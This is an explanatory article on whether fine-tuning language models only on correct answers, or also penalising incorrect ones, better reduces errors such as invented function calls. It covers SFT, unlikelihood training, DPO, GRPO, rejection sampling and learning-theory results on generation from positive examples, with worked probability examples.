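# Fine-tuning language models on correct answers alone, compared with also penalising incorrect ones

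## Two ways to train a model away from an unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a language model responds, after its main training on a large body of text. One use is to make unwanted behaviours, such as stating false facts or calling functions that do not exist, less common. Developers can train the model on good outputs only, making each more likely, and discard the bad ones. Alternatively, they can keep the bad outputs as well and train the model to make them less likely. Training on good outputs alone is simpler and more stable, and it remains a standard part of how developers train current models. However, it may concentrate the model on the outputs in the training set without teaching it the boundary between good and bad outputs.

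### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Since an exponential is never zero, no answer has zero probability, so training can make a bad answer very rare but not impossible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a model which gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one.

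To fine-tune a model, the developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the probabilities the model gives to answers are far from the desired ones. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights in small steps that lower the loss. All prompts share the same weights, so a step that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

Suppose a programmer asks a model which function in a code library does a certain job. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a valid call that the training data will demonstrate, 0.25 to another valid call that works equally well, 0.25 to a plausible call to a function that does not exist, and 0.10 to nonsense. These numbers are made up, and each call is treated as a single item, though real calls span several tokens. Models do invent functions in practice. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) built training data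 to counter this by having three leading code models write convincing errors of four types: invented methods, invented parameters, undefined variables and false imports.

The valid set is all the acceptable outputs for a prompt, here the two working calls. The validity boundary separates them from all other outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into valid strings and errors, and defines a model's error rate as the total probability it puts on the errors, which is 0.35 in the example. A negative example is an incorrect output that training makes less likely, and a near-miss is a plausible one, like the invented call. Coverage, or breadth, is how much of the valid set the model can still produce. A model that gives only the demonstrated call makes no errors on this prompt but covers only half the valid set.

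Where the training answers come from also matters, especially when incorrect ones are penalised. On-policy answers are sampled from the model in its current state. Off-policy answers come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training is rarely strictly on-policy, because sampling often runs in parallel with the updates and lags behind them. A model seldom samples an answer to which it already assigns a very low probability, so on-policy training seldom penalises such an answer, whereas off-policy training can penalise it repeatedly.

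### The losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target answers. For a prompt x and a target answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(SFT) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the target's token at position t, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Σₜ sums over all positions, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss equals minus the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. For the demonstrated call that is −log 0.40, or about 0.92, and it approaches zero as the call's probability approaches one. When every target is a correct output, training on this loss is positive-only fine-tuning. The invented call is not in the formula, so any change in its probability is a side effect. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) likewise observe in *ORPO* that this loss, also called cross-entropy,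 does not directly penalise tokens outside the answer.

Unlikelihood training adds one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wrote the loss at position t as

L(UL) = − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − α Σ log(1 − p(c | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The first term is the SFT loss again. In the second, c is a token that should not come next, Σ sums over a list of such tokens, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If c is the invented call, its penalty starts at −log 0.75, about 0.29, and shrinks to zero as the call's probability does. The penalty cannot go below zero, so once an answer's probability is close to zero, reducing it further barely lowers the loss.

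Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt and minimise

L(DPO) = − log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

In this formula, p is the model in training and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the starting point. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between zero and one. The positive constant β, 0.1 by default in their experiments, controls how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms and falls as that difference grows. A model that raises the probability of the demonstrated call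 from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers that of the invented one from 0.25 to 0.10 therefore gets the same loss as a model that lowers them to 0.20 and 0.04.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline called "unlikelihood", which differs from the 2019 loss of the same name. Their baseline minimises log p(y⁻ | x) itself, which falls without limit as the bad answer's probability goes to zero. On summarisation, the resulting model produced strings of the word "when". This is evidence against unbounded penalties, but the experiment did not test the 2019 loss.

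Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of a fixed list of good and bad ones. The model answers each prompt several times, and a program checks each answer, such as by comparing a final number with the correct one or running tests on code. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open set of models and training methods, introduced the name. In its version, the reward is 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

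An incorrect answer that scores zero is usually still penalised, because the algorithms compare each answer's score with some expected score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score of all the answers to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose the model answers the library question twenty times, giving thirteen valid answers and seven invalid ones, in line with their probabilities. If valid answers score one and invalid ones zero, each valid answer gets a weight of about +0.73 and each invalid one about −1.36. A negative weight makes an answer less likely. A test of whether the code works also rewards the second valid call, which no one had demonstrated.

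### Rejection sampling

A developer who has a checker can also use it for positive-only training, through a method called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. As *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones (typically the correct ones), and runs SFT on those. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Where no automatic check exists, the developer can instead rank the answers with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

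Positive-only training uses the same loss as SFT, but its targets can include several valid answers instead of a single human demonstration. In the library example, the filter removes the invented call and the nonsense and keeps both valid calls, in the ratio of 0.40 to 0.25. A model that fitted the kept answers exactly would give them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Whether positive-only training favours one valid answer over the rest therefore depends on how many valid answers reach the training set.

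Filtering discards a lot of data. The developers of *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for Indian engineering entrance examinations, sampled four solutions to each question, and for 31,470 questions none of the four was correct. Those questions were used only in RLVR, not in SFT. For software agents, which edit code over many steps, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that filtering removes about 61% of the runs in one widely used dataset. Many steps in those failed runs are sound, so they had another model label the steps and trained on the failed runs too, keeping the harmful steps as context but excluding them from the loss. The resulting model solved 32.2% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 30.9% when whole runs were filtered out and 28.5% when nothing was. None of the three methods penalises errors. Errors can therefore be of some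 use as context even when training the model to reproduce them does harm.

A filter also removes only the errors its check can detect. A solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a check of only the last line will pass it. In this literature, "correct" often means only that the final answer is right.

### From repetitive text to reasoning models

Lowering the scores of wrong outputs is an old idea in machine learning. Welleck and colleagues, who trace their version to methods such as the structured perceptron of 2002, used it to reduce repetition. Language models of the time tended to fall into loops when they always chose the most probable next token. One continued a sentence about the languages in a song with "Portuguese" dozens of times. In text from an ordinarily trained model, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Penalising tokens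 that had already appeared reduced the figure to 28.3%. A further 1,500 updates, which penalised repeated sequences in the model's own continuations, reduced it to 5.8%. The final model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, and crowdworkers preferred it in 82% of comparisons. Repetition is an easy case in one respect, because a simple rule can list the bad tokens, whereas no such rule exists for functions that a library doesn't contain.

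Preference training also contrasts better outputs with worse ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model is trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a higher reward while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. On summarisation, this gave no significant improvement over the starting model, while a judge model rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time.

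In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended filtered positive-only training to reasoning. They had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, nearly matching a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. They also noted that progress stops once the model fails to solve any new problems, because it learns nothing from failures. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there, which turned some failures into further positive examples.

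DeepSeek made the approach prominent again. After a round of reinforcement learning, its developers sampled from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). They added about 200,000 other samples, used the combined set for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned smaller models on the same 800,000 samples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the comparison that drew attention, in which a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these samples solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while one of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. This is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because the better model learned from the outputs of a far stronger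 one, which had itself been trained partly with penalties on wrong answers.

Xiong and colleagues made a closer comparison by training with both methods on the model's own samples. A refined form of rejection sampling averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. By 2026, developers often combined the two approaches. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for controlling robots and other physical systems, went through SFT on about a million filtered examples between two stages of reinforcement learning.

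### The question

In a controlled comparison, two copies of one model are trained on the same prompts and the same correct answers, and one copy also receives incorrect answers, with a loss that makes them less likely. The aim is to find out what the penalty improves on prompts that neither copy has seen, and what it makes worse. Many published comparisons are less controlled. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, observes that SFT differs from GRPO in two ways, because it has no negative examples and its data are not on-policy. Either difference could explain a gap between their results.

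The answer also depends on what counts as success. The table shows the library example for the model before training and for two models that training could produce.

| Output | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid call, demonstrated | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Valid call, not demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Invented call | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
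| Total on bad outputs | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

If success means putting less probability on bad outputs, A and B do equally well, since both halve the error rate. Success can also mean distinguishing bad outputs from good ones, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate task called Is-It-Valid. They turn a language model into a classifier by labelling an output valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 classifies all four of B's outputs correctly. No threshold does so for A, because it gives the second valid call and the invented one the same probability, as the untrained model did. Even for B, one prompt is not enough evidence. A model may learn that one function does not exist and still invent another for the next library, so the test has to use new prompts.

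"Shrinking", the usual complaint about positive-only training, is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean lost variety among good outputs. The demonstrated call's share of the probability on valid calls rises from 62% before training to 85% in A but is 61% in B, so only A has narrowed in this sense. Shrinking can also mean less probability on everything the training data did not demonstrate, which falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in A and to 0.50 in B. This fall is desirable when the invented call loses probability, but not when the other valid call does. Entropy, a common measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over outputs, drops in both models and cannot distinguish these two cases.

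## What learning theory says can be learned from valid examples alone

In the library example, fine-tuning only on the demonstrated call gives the model no examples of the other valid call or the invented one. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, has results on whether valid examples alone are enough to tell the two apart. Some results prove that this is impossible with any amount of data, while others guarantee success after a couple of thousand examples. They differ in what information the learner starts with and how much of the valid set it has to cover.

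### Fitting a model to valid data

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example in which valid points fill an irregular region of the plane and the training data are random points from that region. The learner must model them with a uniform distribution over some rectangle. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, selects the model that gives the training data the highest probability. Here that is the smallest rectangle containing all the data, since any rectangle that leaves out a data point gives that point probability zero.

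Suppose the valid region is an L made up of the left column and bottom row of a ten-by-ten grid. The L has 19 cells, but the smallest rectangle containing it is the whole grid, which includes 81 invalid cells. A rectangle over the bottom row alone includes no invalid cells and covers 10 of the 19 valid ones. A learner that sees only valid examples cannot tell that this smaller rectangle is the better choice, because the 81 empty cells could be either invalid or valid but absent from the examples.

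Hanneke and colleagues therefore score a model q on two measures, where p is the true distribution of the data:

Loss(q) = average of L(q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p

Inv(q) = probability that an output drawn from q is invalid

The first measure is the coverage loss. It uses a function L that falls as q(x), the probability the model gives example x, rises. L has an upper limit M; one such function is the smaller of M and log(1/q(x)). The SFT loss has no upper limit, so it is infinite if the model gives even one training example zero probability. With the limit, a model can give some training examples zero probability to avoid errors and still have a finite loss. The second measure is the invalidity, which is the same quantity as the error rate in the library example.

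The learner receives samples from p, all valid, and can also submit any output to an oracle that reports whether it is invalid. It has a class Q of candidate models, such as all the rectangles. It succeeds if the model it returns has a coverage loss within ε₁ of that of the best error-free model in Q and an invalidity of at most ε₂. A proper learner has to return a member of Q, while an improper one can return any distribution. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a proper learner can need exponentially many oracle queries, whereas an improper one needs only polynomially many.

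The proof of the exponential lower bound uses boxes, which are higher-dimensional rectangles. As an analogy, suppose dishes are made from d ingredients, a third of which are on a secret list. A dish is valid if it has fewer than d/6 ingredients, or if all its ingredients are on the list. Each training example is a dish with a single ingredient, and every ingredient is equally common. Each model in the class has its own set of allowed ingredients and includes each of them in a dish with probability one half. The best error-free model allows exactly the ingredients on the secret list. Any other model with the same coverage allows at least one ingredient that is off the list, and more than a quarter of its dishes are invalid, so the learner has to find the list exactly.

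The training dishes are the same whatever the list is, so they don't help identify it. Most queries don't help either, because a dish with fewer than d/6 ingredients is always valid and one with more than d/3 is always invalid. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of e^(d/216) possible lists, which is more than a trillion for 6,000 ingredients. These lists overlap so little that querying a dish between those two sizes eliminates at most one of them.

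An improper learner can avoid such searches. In a simpler case, every model in the class outputs 0 half the time and some other number the rest of the time. The data are all zeros, and only one of the other numbers is valid. A proper learner has to search for that number, but an improper one can output 0 every time.

In each round, the general algorithm for improper learners fits a model to the valid data while giving zero probability to every output on a list of known errors. It then samples from this model, submits the samples to the oracle and adds any errors to the list. If no model passes the check within a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm picks one of them at random, keeps only the outputs that some later model could also produce, and replaces the rest with a known valid output. The number of queries grows in proportion to M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂), where |Q| is the number of models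 in the class.

The negative examples here are on-policy, since they come from the learner's own mistakes. But the algorithm also filters the finished model's outputs, which fine-tuning does not do. A fine-tuned network still belongs to its original class, so the exponential lower bound is the more relevant part of the result. It shows that a learner confined to its class can fail even with access to negative examples, if it gets too few of them.

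Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that a proper learner without an oracle can fail even when its class has only two models. In their simplest case, the training data are true statements from a set A. One model produces only statements from a set B, the other only statements from a set C, and the three sets do not overlap. The statements in either B or C are also true, but the learner cannot tell which from the data, so it may return a model whose every output is false. This case is rather artificial, so they also prove a version in which both models overlap with the data. An improper learner can avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but it then produces nothing new. If the set of true statements belongs to a known and fairly simple family, an improper learner can generalise without false outputs, though a proper one can still fail.

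### Generation in the limit

In another line of work, the learner has unlimited data and can use any algorithm. Mark Gold introduced this setting in 1967. A language is an infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a countable collection of languages (L₁, L₂, L₃, …). An adversary picks one of them, K, and lists its strings in any order, eventually including every one. In Gold's version, the learner must settle on K after at most finitely many wrong guesses. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most interesting collections, including the regular languages, a simple class that programmers use to describe text patterns.

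In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan replaced identification with an easier task. The learner only has to output new strings, and from some point on all of them must belong to K. They found an algorithm that achieves this for every countable collection. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the algorithm as building a chain of candidate languages in which each one lies inside the one before. K is somewhere in the chain, but the algorithm cannot determine where. Any language further down than K contains only strings of K, so strings from far enough down the chain belong to K. However, the algorithm loses breadth, because it draws on a smaller and smaller part of K as more data arrive.

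*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up by the same three authors, gives an example that uses integers in place of strings. Its collection of languages contains the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set {i, i+1, i+2, …}. If the first three examples are 5, 8 and 3, every language that contains them also contains 9, so 9 is a safe output. The learner can always output one more than the highest number so far.

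Breadth is harder, because the learner has to decide whether to include 2, which is an error if K starts at 3 but valid if K is the set of all integers. A learner that treats the lowest number seen so far as the bottom of K will eventually be right if K has a bottom, but if K is the set of all integers, it will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers. A learner that assumes K is the set of all integers will include infinitely many invalid numbers whenever K has a bottom.

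No other rule works either. The adversary can list 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner settles on exactly the numbers from 0 up, which it must do eventually because K might be that set. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner settles on the numbers from −1 up, then does the same from −2, and so on. Continued forever, this process lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers, yet the learner's answer is too small infinitely often. The learner fails on the same sequence even if it is allowed to leave out any finite number of valid strings.

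Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this failure is general. If a collection cannot be identified from positive examples, no generator can eventually produce only valid strings while remaining able to produce all of them. Their first proof covered a broad family of generators, including any that produces text token by token with finite computation per token. The follow-up paper removed this restriction and showed that the task remains impossible even for the regular languages when the generator may omit finitely many valid strings. The results also hold when examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string of K a nonzero probability.

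Negative examples remove the obstacle. Suppose the adversary lists all the integers and labels each one valid or invalid. If K starts at 3, the learner eventually sees that 2 is invalid and 3 is valid, so it knows where K starts. For other countable collections, the learner can go through its numbered list of languages and choose the first that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong language ahead of K differs from K on some string, and the learner rules that language out once it sees the string's label. Gold had already shown that labelled examples make every countable collection identifiable. Kalavasis and colleagues extended this result to generation with full breadth, where the probability of failure falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

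In the integer example, the near-miss 2 is a much more useful negative example than −1,000. Given that 3 is valid, learning that 2 is invalid leaves only one possible language, while learning that −1,000 is invalid leaves 1,003. But a single distant error is still enough for learning in the limit, because it rules out the set of all integers and the valid examples will eventually include the smallest member of K. Theorems about the limit are therefore little help in choosing which negative examples to collect.

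*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) measures how much feedback helps with finite collections of languages, where valid examples alone are eventually enough. With f queries about validity, a learner needs only as many examples as it would for whichever sub-collection with f fewer languages requires the most. For example, if two languages share exactly ten strings, a learner without queries may need eleven different examples before it can be sure of always having a valid new string to output. With one query about a string that belongs to only one of the languages, it can identify the correct language before seeing any examples.

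Breadth also seems easier to achieve when it is measured over all the strings a learner outputs over time, instead of the set it could produce at one moment. In the integer example, whenever the adversary lists a new lowest number, the learner can safely output the numbers above it that the adversary skipped. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei had earlier found an algorithm that, for every countable collection, eventually outputs at least half of K, in a precise sense of density. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples.

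Panigrahi and colleagues (July 2026) also let the learner keep making errors forever, limiting only how often it makes them. They construct a collection for which some algorithm's error rate falls to zero, although no algorithm ever stops making errors. For every β above zero, they construct another for which the lowest achievable error rate is β. Allowing more errors does not always make greater breadth possible. For any breadth α up to one half, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve an error rate of β and a breadth of α together, but cannot achieve a lower error rate, whatever its breadth, or a greater breadth, whatever its error rate.

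Each of these collections is uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include all its languages. Countable collections require only finitely many errors and always allow a breadth of one half. There are only countably many computer programs, so any collection of languages that programs can define is countable. The hierarchy of error rates therefore does not imply that language models have a minimum error rate.

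### From generating to classifying

The bound that Kalai and colleagues derive from their Is-It-Valid problem does give a minimum error rate, under certain conditions. Their test is an equal mixture of valid outputs from the training distribution and errors chosen uniformly from the set E of all errors. The probability threshold for classifying an output as valid is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. With V for the set of valid outputs, the bound is

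err ≥ 2 · err(IIV) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and err(IIV) is the share of the test that the model misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of valid examples below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it is less than the total probability the model puts on those errors. The share of valid examples below the threshold differs by δ from the total probability the model puts below it. Each valid output below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account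 for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Birthdays are an example of how the bound applies. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. This is because the share of facts that appear once estimates how many the text leaves out, and the model cannot work those out from a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved this special case, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". In the earlier library example, with two valid outputs and two invalid ones, |V|/|E| is 1, so the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero. In practice, however, a library lacks far more functions than it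 has, so the ratio is small.

The bound does not show that errors would supply something valid examples lack. The training set for Is-It-Valid includes labelled errors, and classifiers still fail on birthdays, because learning that someone was not born on 29 August rules out one date for that person and none for anyone else. Errors also cannot help a model that cannot represent the distinction between valid and invalid text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so if the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time.

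A model can still learn to abstain on facts it does not know. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training after the main stage. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ. The standard training loss keeps δ small, because training tends to scale the probabilities above the threshold up or down whenever that would lower the loss. Reinforcement learning does not keep δ small in this way. Correct demonstrations can include "I don't know", so a model can learn to abstain without penalties.

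### When valid examples are enough

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, return to the 2018 setting with a more favourable assumption, that the class Q contains the true distribution p. The class of rectangles did not, since the valid region was not a rectangle. They prove that maximum likelihood then needs no oracle. With probability at least 1 − η, the selected model has an invalidity of at most ε₂ and is within ε₁ of p, if the number of valid examples is of the order of

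(log|Q| + log(1/η)) / min(ε₁², ε₂)

Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs.

Validity is learned quickly from valid examples alone because a model that puts probability on invalid outputs fits those examples less well. If it puts a probability of ε₂ or more on invalid outputs, it has at most 1 − ε₂ left for valid ones. Averaged over possible training sets of n examples, the ratio of its likelihood to that of p is therefore at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ, and the chance that it fits the data as well as p does is no greater than this. With a million candidate models, a tolerated invalidity of 1% and a 1% risk of failure, about 1,800 valid examples are enough.

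This does not contradict the theorems about the limit, which require the learner to cover every string. Suppose the integers in the earlier example are random draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner treats the lowest one so far as the bottom. The learner never makes an error. The chance that the next draw is lower than all n previous ones is at most 1/(n + 1), so after 999 examples the learner misses, on average, at most 0.1% of what the source produces. If K is the set of all integers, the learner still leaves out infinitely many of them, but those are rarely drawn.

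The guarantee covers only what the source of the data produces. If the demonstrations in the library example always use the same call, then p gives the other valid call a probability of zero, and a model that learns p perfectly never uses it. The theorem does not guarantee that such a model has learned that the other call works and the invented one does not. When Q does not contain p, negative labels become useful again, and a small number can be enough if the boundary is simple. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that about D/ε₂ queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the models that fit well are valid a fixed share of the time. D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the possible boundaries are.

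Often a user needs only one good answer to each question. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this goal and find that maximum likelihood can fail where another method that uses only correct examples succeeds. In their smallest case, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first hypothesis only 0 is ever correct, and under the second both answers always are. All the demonstrations are 0. A model that answers 0 to the demonstrated questions and 1 to every new question has the highest possible likelihood, because it fits the demonstrations perfectly and is consistent with the second hypothesis. But its new answers are all wrong if the first hypothesis is true, whereas always answering 0 is correct under both.

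Their alternative gives each hypothesis about correctness an initial weight of 1 and picks the answer accepted by the hypotheses with the most total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it discards any hypothesis that rejects it. It then doubles the weight of any remaining hypothesis that rejects the learner's own answer, even though it never finds out whether that answer was wrong. With R hypotheses, the total weight starts at R and never rises, while the weight of the true hypothesis doubles with each mistake. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ R mistakes, or about 20 for a million hypotheses. In this setting, maximum likelihood fails because of how it uses correct examples, not because it lacks incorrect ones.

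### Are prohibitions easier to specify?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, gives a different reason for favouring negative examples. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on context and on many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify them. Cheng describes prohibitions, by contrast, as discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores any, and Cheng claims that after enough of them, almost any remaining response is acceptable. As evidence, Cheng cites several methods that work well with bad outputs alone.

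Adding prohibitions can only shrink the set of permitted responses, but unacceptable ones may always remain. If K starts at 3 in the integer example, a learner could rule out 0, −1, −2 and so on forever without excluding 1 or 2. Learning a person's birthday takes one positive example or 364 negative ones.

Cheng's list of prohibitions is finite because its entries are rules. "Do not fabricate citations" is one rule, but a model could fabricate any number of citations. A model trained on some of these fabrications has to learn to recognise the rest, which is the Is-It-Valid problem again. Some prohibitions also depend on context, since a call that fails in one version of a library may work in the next.

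In the theory of learning in the limit, valid examples can show that a learner's boundary is too narrow but not that it is too wide, which is Gold's problem. A learner that sees only invalid examples has the opposite problem, because they can show only that the boundary is too wide. Cheng explains the success of negative-only training by arguing that a pretrained model already gives plausible answers more probability, so the probability taken away from errors goes to good alternatives. This may well be right, but it depends on the pretrained model and not on prohibitions being finite in number. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. The paper contrasts prohibitions with preference comparisons, so it does not show that prohibitions are better than correct demonstrations.

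### What carries over to a pretrained model

Kalavasis and colleagues present their result on negative examples as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The result is suggestive, but several of its assumptions do not hold for fine-tuning. The learner in the theorem starts with only a list of possible languages. A pretrained model has already been trained on corrections, error messages and documentation that lists a library's functions, which all contain information about what is invalid, so fine-tuning it on correct answers alone is not learning from valid examples alone in the theorem's sense. Pretraining may also supply the kind of prior knowledge about the facts that Wu and colleagues found necessary, though their theorem cannot establish whether it does so for a particular behaviour.

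The theorems about the limit also define success differently. A generator is valid if it gives no probability to any invalid string, and it has full breadth if it gives some probability to every valid string. An ordinary language model uses the softmax function, which gives every string some probability, so it has full breadth but is never valid in this sense, however it is trained. A developer cares about how much probability the errors have, which these definitions don't measure. A learner can also make any finite number of errors and still satisfy the theorems.

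Bounds for finite samples avoid these problems, but they are far too loose for large networks. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the logarithm of the number of models in a class as roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Under Rittler and Chaudhuri's formula, a network with seven billion parameters of 32 bits each would then need about 15 trillion valid examples to guarantee an invalidity of 1%. Fine-tuning sets are vastly smaller. Training that starts from a good model probably needs far fewer examples than the bound, but the theorem does not show how many.

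Finally, the theorems do not describe gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training. In Gold's setting, a learner given labelled errors discards whole languages at a time, whereas penalising one answer during training also shifts the probabilities of others. In the smallest example from Joshi and colleagues, at least one model with the highest likelihood fails on new questions, while others do not. Which of these a fine-tuned model resembles depends on where training starts and how each update affects answers outside the training set.

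## What one training step does to right and wrong answers

For a single prompt, a short calculation shows how one step of gradient descent affects every possible answer. The calculation below first treats the logits of the four library calls as free parameters, so training can change each one separately. In a real network, the logits depend on shared weights, which changes some of the results.

### The gradients

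Let zᵢ be the logit of answer i. The log-probability of a target answer t is

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The target's own logit appears in both terms, and every other logit appears only in the second. The derivatives are

∂ log pₜ / ∂zₜ = 1 − pₜ

∂ log pₜ / ∂zᵢ = −pᵢ for every other answer i

An SFT step of size 1 adds these derivatives to the logits. The demonstrated call has a probability of 0.40, so its logit rises by 0.60. The logits of the other valid call and the invented one each fall by 0.25, and the logit of the nonsense falls by 0.10. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a flow, in which each other answer's logit loses an amount equal to that answer's probability and the target's logit gains the total.

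Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of all four products. For the demonstrated call, the product is 0.40 × e^0.60 = 0.729. The four products add up to 1.209, so the call's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.729/1.209 = 0.603. Real training steps are far smaller but change the probabilities in the same direction.

A penalty that lowers the log-probability of the invented call reverses the signs. The invented call's logit falls by 0.75, while the others rise by 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. A DPO-type step both raises the log-probability of the demonstrated call and lowers that of the invented one. The demonstrated call's logit rises by 1 and the invented call's falls by 1, while the changes to the other two answers cancel.

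| Output | Before | SFT on the demonstrated call | Penalty on the invented call | DPO-type step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid call, demonstrated | 0.400 | 0.603 | 0.521 | 0.711 |
| Valid call, not demonstrated | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.280 | 0.163 |
| Invented call | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| Nonsense | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| Total on valid calls | 0.650 | 0.764 | 0.801 | 0.874 |

All three steps raise the total probability of valid calls, but SFT leaves the second valid call and the invented one equally likely. After either of the other steps, the second valid call is about 2.7 times as likely as the invented one.

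The DPO-type step gives the highest total valid probability, but it reduces variety slightly more than SFT does. The second valid call's probability drops to 0.163 even though its logit is unchanged, because the demonstrated call's higher logit increases the sum used to normalise every answer's probability. The demonstrated call's share of the valid probability rises from 62% to 81%, compared with 79% under SFT and 65% under the penalty alone.

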